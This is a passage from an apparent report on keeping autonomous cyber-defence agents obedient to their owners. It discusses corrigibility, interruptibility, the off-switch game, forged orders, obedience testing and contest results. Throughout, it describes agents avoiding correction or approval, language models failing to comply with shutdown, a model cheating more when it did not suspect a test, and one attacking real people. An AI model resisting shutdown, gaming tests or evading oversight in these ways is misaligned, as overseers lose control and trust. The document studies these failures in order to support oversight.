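Changing *c* doesn't help, because the ratio rewards the same behaviour whatever its weight. The first term may partly offset this, since an unreported attacker might attack the real servers, but it counts only the attacks that the intrusion detection systems detect. The ratio is also undefined until the first false alarm. Adding one to the denominator fixes that, but the agent still scores higher for making seven calls (3) than for making all twelve (2.25).

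### Rewards that make asking worthwhile

The simplest fix is to subtract false alarms instead of dividing by them. Another is to penalise missed attacks. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives the agent and its overseer a shared reward, with a large penalty for each unsafe action and a small one for each request and each review. In one experiment, the penalties were 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 for each request or review. The last row below applies those numbers to AGENTX, counting each missed attack as an unsafe action.

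| Reward | All 12 calls | Only the 7 surest | The agent should call when an attack is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified ÷ false | 3 | 6 | 75% likely, after six justified calls and one false |
| Justified − false | 6 | 5 | 50% likely |
| Justified − false − 5 × missed | 6 | −10 | 14% likely |
| −50 per missed attack, −0.2 per call | −2.4 | −151.4 | 0.4% likely |

All three repairs favour making the doubtful calls, but they work less well with the detector from the earlier base-rate example, which raised about 1,100 alarms, of which 9% were real. If the agent couldn't tell those alarms apart, it would learn to report none of them under the second and third rewards. Under the last, it would learn to report them all, and analysts would need about 92 hours to check them. The owner therefore has to set the penalty for a request according to how busy the analysts are, and improve the detector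 if no penalty gives an acceptable result.

An agent rewarded for each justified call can also raise its score by reporting one attack in five separate calls. Penalising missed attacks avoids this, but somebody has to find the attacks the agent missed. That is easy in a simulation, where the designers know about every attack, and hard on a real network.

Overman and Bayati tested their reward on an agent that had learned to cross a grid before they added lava to its route. They left its route-finding unchanged and trained a separate layer to choose between acting and asking, while a simulated overseer learned when to step in. The overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so it corrected the agent with a random safe move. The share of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent and overseer went from intervening about half the time to 28% of the time.

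This is encouraging, because even an overseer who knew less than the agent about the task prevented the harm. Overman and Bayati also trained language models on 144 office-style tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, but a second language model played the human. Neither experiment included a jammed link, so neither shows that the agent would keep asking after a long silence.

To keep the agent willing to ask, the owner can exclude unanswered requests from its learning. In the earlier example, the estimate for asking would then stay near 8, and the agent would still ask when it got back to base. It would also keep asking throughout the jamming, at an average loss of 1 per decision, though the fallback rule would limit each wait.

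The owner could avoid much of that loss by setting in advance when the agent asks. The workshop report proposes tying an agent's autonomy to emission control, the military rules on when a force may transmit. Under radio silence, the agent would follow defaults that the operator knows beforehand. When communications allow, the operator could override many of them. The agent then wouldn't have to learn whether asking is worthwhile, but it could still learn to avoid the rule, for example by choosing actions that never need approval.

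### Corrigibility

An agent that can find loopholes in a reward might also find ways to avoid correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not deceive them, it should repair or at least report broken safety measures, and any new agents it creates must also be corrigible.

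Soares and colleagues assume an agent that chooses whatever action maximises its expected *utility*, a number that measures how well an outcome meets its goal. Such an agent has a reason to resist shutdown whatever its goal, because it usually can't achieve that goal once it is off. Penalising resistance may only lead it to search for forms of resistance that the penalties don't cover. They compare such penalties to a refrigerating element added to fix a toaster that burns bread.

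One method, called *utility indifference*, compensates the agent for being shut down. If the agent expects a utility of 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, it receives an extra 8 when somebody presses the shutdown button. It then gains nothing by blocking the button or by pressing it itself, and it does shut down when told to.

The method also fails to make the agent keep its copies obedient. The compensation covers any loss from having disobedient copies, so the agent won't accept even a slight inconvenience to prevent them. Blue-17, for example, might install a copy of itself without a working stop function to save a little memory.

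The agent also has a reason to arrange its own shutdown when things go badly. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss, but the same reasoning applies to a fight with malware. Suppose the agent scores 10 if it wins and 0 if it loses, with equal chances. If it simply fights, it expects to score 5. If it first arranges for somebody to shut it down whenever it loses, it stays running only when it wins. The compensation it gets for being shut down is based on the cases where it stays running, so it now expects 10, although it is no more likely to win.

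Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had found a solution that met all their requirements. The main objection to applying their argument here is that most defence agents are much simpler than the agents they had in mind. Soares and colleagues agree that it is easy to make a simple program stop, and that the problem arises only when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown button or manipulating people.

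A cyber-defence agent can cut itself off from its owner more easily than most agents, however, because its ordinary tools block connections, end processes and revoke passwords. If it mistook its command node for an attacker, it could block the node with a single firewall rule. The owner should therefore put the command channel and the stop function beyond the reach of those tools, whatever the agent's goals are.

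### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid being stopped without reasoning about it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather it fetched boxes.

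A defence agent could learn a similar lesson if analysts often stopped it from isolating servers. It might switch to deleting files, which analysts were slower to notice.

Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their design, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't count as part of the task. The learning method then has to exclude the replacement behaviour when estimating the value of the agent's own choices. Q-learning, a common method, already does this because it calculates its estimates as if the agent will take the best available action next, whatever it really does. Sarsa, another method, uses the action the agent really takes, so interruptions bias its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change to Sarsa removes the bias in the long run.

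The proofs for these two methods require conditions that a live network can't meet. The agent must be able to get from any situation to any other, which is impossible once it has deleted the only copy of a file. It must also keep trying every action in every situation, so it sometimes has to carry on after somebody has pressed the button. This is acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital, even though it happens less and less often as training continues.

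They also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, are as easy to make safe. Developers often train language models with such methods. Safety is also harder to ensure when several agents learn side by side, because they may learn from each other's interruptions as well as their own, according to *Dynamic safe interruptibility for decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AICA agents that share their experience could pass on a habit of avoiding the analyst.

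The main objection is that the agent doesn't learn from being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong assume that its reward is already correct, so it has nothing to learn. But if an analyst stops an agent because its reward is wrong, the agent will repeat the mistake when it restarts unless the owner also corrects the reward.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats an interruption as information. In its model, a robot aims to do what its human wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide. A rational human stops the action if it would do harm and otherwise allows it. Waiting is therefore never worse for the robot than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

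This gives the agent a reason to obey that comes from its own goal, so it doesn't need compensation for being shut down. But the incentive shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, which a learning agent usually does over time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful.

The result depends on the human choosing well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a proof that a robot dealing with a fallible human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. An agent that treats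 its best guess as fact may therefore override an analyst who sometimes makes mistakes.

The agent may also be wrong about what it should value. In a game from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), the agent has the wrong goal 5% of the time and then does 50 units of harm. That averages 2.5 units of harm, while the most it can gain is 2. Giving the human a shutdown option doesn't help if the agent is free to ignore it. If the designers hard-code the agent to shut down on command, the human can make the game worth playing.

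The most serious objection for cyber defence is that the agent and its owner know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has obtained some code to delete files. The assistant knows which version of the operating system the code suits, and the user knows which version is installed. All four combinations are equally likely:

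| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version installed | +3 | −5, the computer crashes |
| New version installed | −1, nothing happens | +5 |

If the assistant always asks and can't say which code it has, the user's best policy is to let the code run only on the new version, which earns an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. A fully cooperative assistant with a perfectly rational user therefore does better by sometimes not asking.

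A defence agent is often in this position, because it sees the malware and the owner knows the mission. If the agent could send everything it had observed, the owner could safely make every decision. But a stealthy agent has to keep its messages short, and Garber and colleagues found that adding limited communication can make an agent defer less. They also assume that asking has no downside, which is seldom true during an attack. An owner who wants the agent to ask may therefore have to require it, even where the agent could do better on average by acting alone.

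### When the order may be forged

The off-switch game also assumes that the answer comes from the owner. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth −2 on average, and standing down is worth 0. A sound overseer allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Now suppose that an enemy answers with probability *s* and always chooses the worse option. The enemy blocks the good action and allows the bad one, which earns 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Deferring is then worth

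6(1 − *s*) − 8*s* = 6 − 14*s*

This is better than standing down only while *s* is below 3/7, or about 43%. If waiting for the answer also lowers the payoff by 3, the limit falls to 21%.

The limit depends heavily on how confident the agent is that the action is good:

| Chance that the action is good | Best result without asking | Deferring to a sound overseer | Deferring when an enemy answers | Deferring pays while *s* is below |
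|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 (stand down) | 3 | −14 | 18% |
| 60% | 0 (stand down) | 6 | −8 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 (act) | 9 | −2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 (act) | 9.9 | −0.2 | 2% |

An agent that is 99% sure it is right will stop deferring if it thinks that one answer in 50 is hostile. An overconfident agent will therefore ignore its owner too readily, even over a fairly secure channel. Signatures and the other protections for the command channel keep the enemy out, and by keeping *s* low they also give the agent more reason to obey.

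Whether the agent should follow an answer also depends on what the answer is. In the 60% example, it should follow permission to act only if *s* is below 43%, but an order to stop if *s* is below 57%, because a false permission can cause a loss of 20, while a false stop order only forgoes a gain of 10. The difference would shrink or reverse if standing down let an attack do more damage.

An attacker may try to raise the agent's estimate of *s* by sending crude forgeries. The agent rejects them all, but if it counts them towards *s*, it may start ignoring genuine orders. Only forgeries that pass the authentication check should count towards *s*.

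The designer should do this calculation before deployment, and the agent shouldn't repeat it whenever an order arrives. The owner most needs to stop an agent when its judgement is wrong, and its estimates may then be wrong too. If the designer finds that *s* could be too high, they should use a safer channel or require a second signature. Letting the agent disobey orders it finds suspicious would make it harder to stop in an emergency.

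### Obedience rules for language models

If the agent is built on a language model, its developer can also write rules about obedience. A strict rule could require the model to accept shutdown whenever its owner orders it, and to fail a task rather than work around the owner's limits.

Under a looser rule, the model would work out what its owner wants, using instructions as the main evidence. This resembles the off-switch game and suits vague or incomplete orders, such as "protect payroll this week". For an order to stop, a strict rule is safer because it leaves the model less room to decide that its owner didn't mean it. Under either rule, the software around the model must first check that the order is genuine.

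A written rule also doesn't guarantee obedience. In tests that Palisade Research reported in 2025, some language models failed to comply with shutdown. An owner who builds a defence agent on such a model should be able to stop it without the model's cooperation, by ending its process or withdrawing its passwords.

### Whether to learn during a mission

Training before deployment can teach an agent to ask and obey, but further learning can undo that training. Kott and colleagues describe three options for a mission. The agent can stop learning and rely on what it knew at the start, collect information about attacks without changing its behaviour, or keep learning throughout, in which case even its goals may change.

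| | No learning | Recording only | Learning throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| New malware | The agent can't adapt | The owner can retrain it afterwards | It may adapt during the mission |
| Unanswered requests | No effect on its behaviour | No effect until retraining | It may stop asking |
| What an enemy can teach it | Nothing | False lessons, if the owner misses them | Bad habits that take effect at once |
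| Match with the tested version | Exact | Exact | Weaker over time |

The argument for letting an agent learn throughout its mission is that malware changes quickly, so an agent that stops learning may become out of date if the mission is long. Suppose a frozen agent stops 80% of attacks and a learning one averages 85%. Over a mission with 20 attacks, the learning agent stops one more on average. If learning also has a 5% chance of making the agent ignore its owner, learning is worthwhile only if that failure does less harm than 20 successful attacks. Learning helps less on a short mission because the agent will meet fewer attacks.

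The owner could also freeze only the agent's rules for asking, its response to orders and its reward, while letting it keep learning to recognise malware. Overman and Bayati did the reverse in their experiment, freezing the agent's skill at the task and training the layer that asked.

Partial freezing has a weakness, because the frozen rules still depend on what the agent learns. An agent that must ask whenever it is less than 95% sure will stop asking if learning raises its confidence from 90% to 96%, even though nobody has changed the rule. The owner can prevent this by naming the actions that need approval however confident the agent becomes. For other actions, the agent could use its new knowledge to raise alerts and take reversible steps, but still decide when to ask using its original confidence scores.

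Kott and colleagues point out that training turns an agent into a different one, and that owners will need new ways to certify the result. An agent that learns during a mission raises the same problem when nobody can inspect it. If a vehicle returns to base regularly, the better default is therefore for its agent to record its experience during missions without learning from it. The owner can then remove episodes that an enemy may have staged, retrain the agent and check that it still asks before putting it back into service. The case for letting an agent learn on its own is stronger when it will be away for months, but it should keep a copy of the approved version so that the owner, or a mechanic with a hardware key, can restore it.

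## Testing whether the balance is right

The owner of a retrained agent has to test how well it defends and how well it obeys commands, as well as checking that it still asks for help. An agent may ask for help often but still defend badly, or it may defend well but take an hour to stop when ordered. The owner has to run these tests over communication links as poor as the ones the agent will have in service.

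### What to measure

| Measure | How to test it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Damage prevented | Run the same attacks with and without the agent | Using only one kind of attacker |
| Harm done by the agent | Count the people and services it interrupts, including on days without an attack | Counting false alarms but not their effects |
| Time from order to compliance | Record when the owner sends an order and when the system changes | Stopping the clock at the acknowledgement |
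| Orders obeyed at each quality of link | Drop or delay a fixed share of messages, then repeat with a larger share | Testing only over a perfect link |
| Doubtful cases referred | Plant ambiguous cases and count how many the agent refers to a person | Counting all requests, including needless ones |
| Recovery after a wrong action | Make the agent quarantine a harmless program, then time the repair | Timing the undo command instead of the return of the service |

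Averages can mislead, especially for compliance times, so the owner should report the typical time and the worst one. If 99 stop orders take one second each and one takes an hour, the average is 37 seconds, which isn't close to any of the actual times.

A defence agent's score also depends heavily on the attacker it faces. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, tested two agents in a simulator against its standard attacker, then against one that focused on disruption. Both agents lost about six times as many points to the second attacker.

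### Why one score hides the trade-off

That simulator belongs to the CAGE Challenges, a series of contests in which researchers' agents defend simulated networks. Each agent's result is a single number. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for the second challenge, in which one agent protects a small network. At each step it scores

−0.1 × (compromised computers − 1) − compromised servers − restorations − 10 × successful disruptions

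The best possible score is zero. The formula ignores one computer because the attacker starts with a foothold there.

An agent that restores 50 machines, interrupting whoever is using them, loses 50 points. An agent that never restores anything and lets the attacker disrupt a service five times loses slightly more, because it also loses a little for the compromised machines. A hospital and a bank might disagree strongly about which is better. The scores also don't show whether either agent would obey an order.

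The fourth challenge has the same problem. Rice and colleagues compared its two best-known defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and found a 51-point gap in their scores. About 40 of those points came from the penalty for restoring machines, so most of the gap reflects how often each defender restored them. Chance also affects the ranking. Two identical copies of an agent could differ by up to 15 points over the same 100 scenarios, yet fewer than five points separated first and second place on the contest's leaderboard.

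It is more informative to plot defence against obedience as the link worsens. Imagine two agents:

- The open agent listens for orders all the time. The owner resends each order every ten seconds, so it has six chances to get through in a minute.
- The quiet agent listens once a minute to avoid discovery. Malware disables it less often, so it prevents 90% of the damage, compared with 80% for the open agent.

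| Messages that get through | Open agent: damage prevented | Open agent: orders obeyed within a minute | Quiet agent: damage prevented | Quiet agent: orders obeyed within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 80% | 98% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 47% | 90% | 10% |

A graph of the results plots damage prevented against orders obeyed, with a point for each level of link quality. The two agents are equally obedient over a perfect link, so a test under those conditions would favour the quiet one. If the owner needs 90% of stop orders to work within a minute when half of all messages are lost, only the open agent meets that requirement. The right minimum depends on how much harm the agent could do before it stops.

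Both agents in this example obey every order that reaches them, so better training wouldn't help. The owner should keep separate counts of orders sent, received and carried out, to tell a bad link from a disobedient agent.

### Defenders working in teams

The third and fourth CAGE Challenges come closer to NATO's design because several agents share the defence. In the third, separate agents protect an improvised network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) reports that the links between the drones change constantly and that the best entries used hand-written rules instead of learned behaviour. Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues found the same pattern in *Canaries and Whistles* (2023), although a mixture of rule-based and learning agents did better than either alone.

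The fourth challenge simulates a headquarters, a contractor's network where the attacker starts, and two deployed military networks. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes simulated staff who use these networks and occasionally let the attacker in by falling for a phishing message. The scenario moves from planning through two missions, and each phase changes which parts of the network can communicate. During a mission, the zone carrying it out is isolated. Five agents each defend a different part of the network. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the best entry that did not rely on hand-written rules and reports that it came fifth.

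These results are encouraging for owners who want control, since a person can read a written rule and change it. But the simulated attackers follow scripts, which probably favours rules over learning. Neither contest includes a commander who gives the agents orders, so the scores measure how well a team defends with poor communications but don't measure its obedience.

### Orders that disappear

Rice and colleagues added a supervisor to the fourth challenge, a simple program that could see which machines the attacker controlled and ordered the responsible agent to restore them. They ran it with each defender for 100 episodes against the more disruptive attacker.

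Many of the supervisor's orders had no effect because the simulator discards any order that arrives while the agent is busy with an earlier action. Restoring a machine keeps the agent busy for five steps. The simulator returns no error when it discards an order, and its log records only that the agent was asleep. The researchers then changed the supervisor to give orders only to idle agents.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
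|---|---|---|
| Time the agents were busy | 38.5% | 52.9% |
| Orders carried out if sent at any time | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Orders carried out if sent only to idle agents | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Share of the extra loss recovered, orders sent at any time | 48.7% | 14.0% |
| Share of the extra loss recovered, orders sent only to idle agents | 67.3% | 58.7% |

The "extra loss" is how much more each defender lost against the disruptive attacker than against the standard one. Rice and colleagues had concluded from the first set of results that H-MARL Expert was much harder to direct than KEEP. Most of that difference disappeared once the orders stopped getting lost, and the remaining nine points may be due to chance.

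Against the standard attacker, lost orders made supervision look harmful. H-MARL Expert scored 24 points worse with the supervisor than without it, partly because the simulator deducts points for a restoration order even when it discards the order. When the supervisor sent orders only to idle agents, it made no detectable difference.

These results apply to one simulator and a supervisor with perfect information, which no analyst has. A real agent can also be busy when an order arrives. It should tell the owner if it can't accept an order, and a stop order should interrupt whatever it is doing. Holding other orders until the agent is free is a reasonable compromise. When Rice and colleagues tried this, it worked as well for KEEP as making a new decision once the agent was idle, and slightly less well for H-MARL Expert.

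### Central and separate control

A central defender can combine evidence from the whole network, but it depends on its communication links. *ADAPTD* (2026) compares a central defender with a group of local defenders that each watch part of the network. The two arrangements performed about equally well when the defenders could block connections as well as remove the attacker. Without blocking, the central defender did much better, because when the attacker moved it kept the evidence it had already gathered, while each local defender had to start from nothing. The central arrangement needed far more communication.

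This affects which actions should need approval. If separate agents must ask before every block and the communication link is down, they lose the ability to block, which made them as good as a central defender. Letting them block automatically for a limited time, the default suggested earlier for ordinary connections, would preserve most of that ability.

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, run by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, funds research into agents that defend military systems and help them recover. One of its projects produced *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (2024), in which Wilson, Menzies and colleagues simulated the system that controls a ship's machinery. They trained one team of agents with a shared critic, a component that evaluates the whole team's situation, and another team in which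 each agent learned separately. The team with the critic reached a perfect average score of 1 after 800,000 training steps, while the other reached 0.966 after a million.

The agents need the critic only during training, so they can learn to work together in the laboratory and then operate with little contact. They also coped well with missing information, winning more than 99.5% of simulated episodes when only 90% of attacks raised an alert, and more than 97.5% when only 75% did. These are good results for resilience, but they don't show that the agents would respond to a captain's order.

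### Two contests without a command channel

Two contests run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, provide rare direct evidence of what happens when nobody can correct a system. Teams built *cyber reasoning systems*, which find and repair software flaws by themselves, and could not intervene once the final began.

#### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016

In the first contest, the systems attacked one another's software while repairing their own. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the one-day final (DARPA, 2016). Zurier (2016) reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* that Mayhem had crashed more than halfway through. According to TechBeacon, it did nothing for most of the last part of the contest and then recovered for no obvious reason.

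Mayhem won because it had built a large lead before the crash. It might have lost if the same fault had occurred in the first hour. An agent defending a real network can't rely on an early lead to make up for a later failure.

#### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2025

The final of the second contest lasted about 143 hours. Seven systems, most of which used language models heavily, searched 53 software projects for flaws. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, wrote that the rules strictly prohibited human interaction. *PatchIsland* (2026) points out that any failure could therefore stop a system for good.

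Several systems did stop. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the contest's records and the teams' code. The researchers include organisers and members of competing teams, including the winning team.

| Team | Final score | Fault that nobody could correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | System unavailable for every challenge from one Java project | Not enough to lose first place |
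| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | No recorded activity after the third of seven phases | Any points from the last four phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | No recorded activity after the fourth phase; bursts of invalid repairs | Any points from the last three phases, and a penalty of 16.3 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | A bug in the component that submitted repairs | Most of its points for repairs |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | A crash after it produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and ran out of resources | Nearly everything |

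If neither team had lost points for inaccuracy, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by seven points and taken second place. Most of Theori's invalid repairs came in bursts on one or two challenges, and a person watching could have stopped a burst with a single order.

42-b3yond-6ug's failure is the easiest to trace. The team came second for finding flaws, with 70.1 points, but earned only 14.2 for repairing them. If its ratio of repair points to finding points had matched that of Shellphish, which placed fifth, it would have earned about 80 repair points and risen from sixth place to roughly fourth.

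lkmidas (2025), in *Two-year Recap*, written by the team's main tester about 12 hours before the results came out, describes how the team had put stability ahead of new ideas. In three unscored practice rounds, its engineers found and fixed many faults, including one that had stopped some of the bug-finding programs halfway through. But they added the component that submitted repairs very close to the final deadline, because the organisers had just settled the rules on duplicates. lkmidas called this "a nightmare for testing".

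Team Atlanta, the winner, came close to a similar failure. Its software skipped repairs for any file with "fuzz" in its path, to leave testing code alone. During a last check, the team noticed that the organisers were adding the prefix "ossfuzz" to project names, which could have made the system skip every repair. It fixed the line of code hours before the deadline. The team had also built several independent systems, so that the rest would keep running if one failed. It scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, and most of its advantage came from the later phases, when its closest rivals had stopped working.

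Zhang and colleagues estimate that reliably applying quite basic techniques would have put a system in the top three. They caution that the records are incomplete, so a low score may reflect a fault, a poor strategy or a lack of ability.

Nobody could give these systems orders, so none of them disobeyed one. Their teams mostly needed the command channel for routine work, such as noticing and restarting a stalled component. An agent on a jammed vehicle may need the same help, so the owner should test whether it can detect and restart its own failed parts. The comparison is limited because the systems in the 2025 contest were repairing software and no intruder was trying to disable them.

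### How many trials a claim needs

To claim with 95% confidence that an agent obeys at least 99.9% of stop orders, the owner needs about 3,000 independent trials without a single failure. If the agent's true rate were exactly 99.9%, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 trials.

| Claimed obedience | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
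|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

At ten minutes each, 3,000 trials take three weeks of continuous testing. Simulation is much quicker, but the result covers only conditions like those in the trials. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated network as a program that moves between defined states, and an emulated one as a set of virtual machines. A stop order that always works in a simulator might fail on a virtual machine because a program has frozen or the disk is full. The owner could run most trials in simulation and repeat a smaller set on emulated and real equipment.

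Mixing conditions also weakens the claim. If the owner spreads 3,000 trials evenly over four levels of link quality and three kinds of order, each combination gets 250. Even with no failures, 250 trials support a claim of only about 98.8% for each combination. An enemy who can choose the conditions will choose the worst combination, so the overall figure may be irrelevant.

The trials must also differ from one another. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's evaluation program, when it runs 12 processes in parallel, covers at most 12 distinct episodes, however many the tester requests. A tester who runs 3,000 episodes this way would therefore learn little about how the agent behaves in other situations.

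### When an agent suspects a test

An agent built on a language model may also recognise that it is being tested, which adds to a wider problem of oversight. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems before their release, and its results indicate that several of the properties that make them possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

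A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. But cheema criticises the company for saying little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

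A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect carried over to obedience, an owner whose tests were easy to recognise would greatly underestimate how often the agent would disobey in service, because three thousand trials without a failure would show only that it obeys when its situation looks like a test.

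Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Testers therefore shouldn't excuse a defence agent for ignoring a stop order just because it had written that the exercise wasn't real.

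The owner can make tests harder to recognise by running some of them while the agent is in service. For example, an analyst could send one genuine stop order a day at a random time, wait for the agent to comply and then restart it. A year of these drills without a failure would support a claim of about 99.2% obedience under working conditions. Each drill briefly leaves part of the network undefended, so the owner should stop only one agent at a time and hold no drills during an attack.

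### Warning signs in service

| Sign | What may be wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts approve every request | They no longer read the requests, or the agent is asking about obvious cases | Whether they refuse test requests that they ought to refuse |
| The agent asks less often each month | It has learned to avoid asking, or has become overconfident | How it now handles doubtful cases that it used to refer |
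| Unexplained silence | The link, the agent or one of its components has failed, or malware has disabled it | Network records that don't come from the agent |
| More and more actions under the fallback rule | The link is worse than planned, or somebody is jamming it | Whether outages coincide with particular actions |
| The same mild action, repeated for hours | The agent is getting round the need for approval | The total effect of the repeated actions |
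| A growing list of exceptions | The agent keeps disrupting legitimate work | Which rule causes most of the exceptions |
| Operators switch the agent off | They don't trust it, or can't correct it in any other way | What happened just before they switched it off |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. If analysts approve every real request but catch the test ones, the agent may be right nearly all the time. The owner could then let it take those actions without asking, if mistakes would be easy to undo. A fall in requests may also result from a real improvement in detection.

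Operators who switch the agent off usually have a reason that the owner needs to hear, such as a blocked payroll run or a machine that the agent keeps isolating. The owner should make switching it off easy and ask for a one-line explanation. If operators expect to be blamed, they may unplug the agent or add a broad exception instead, and the owner may not find out that part of the network is undefended until an attack.
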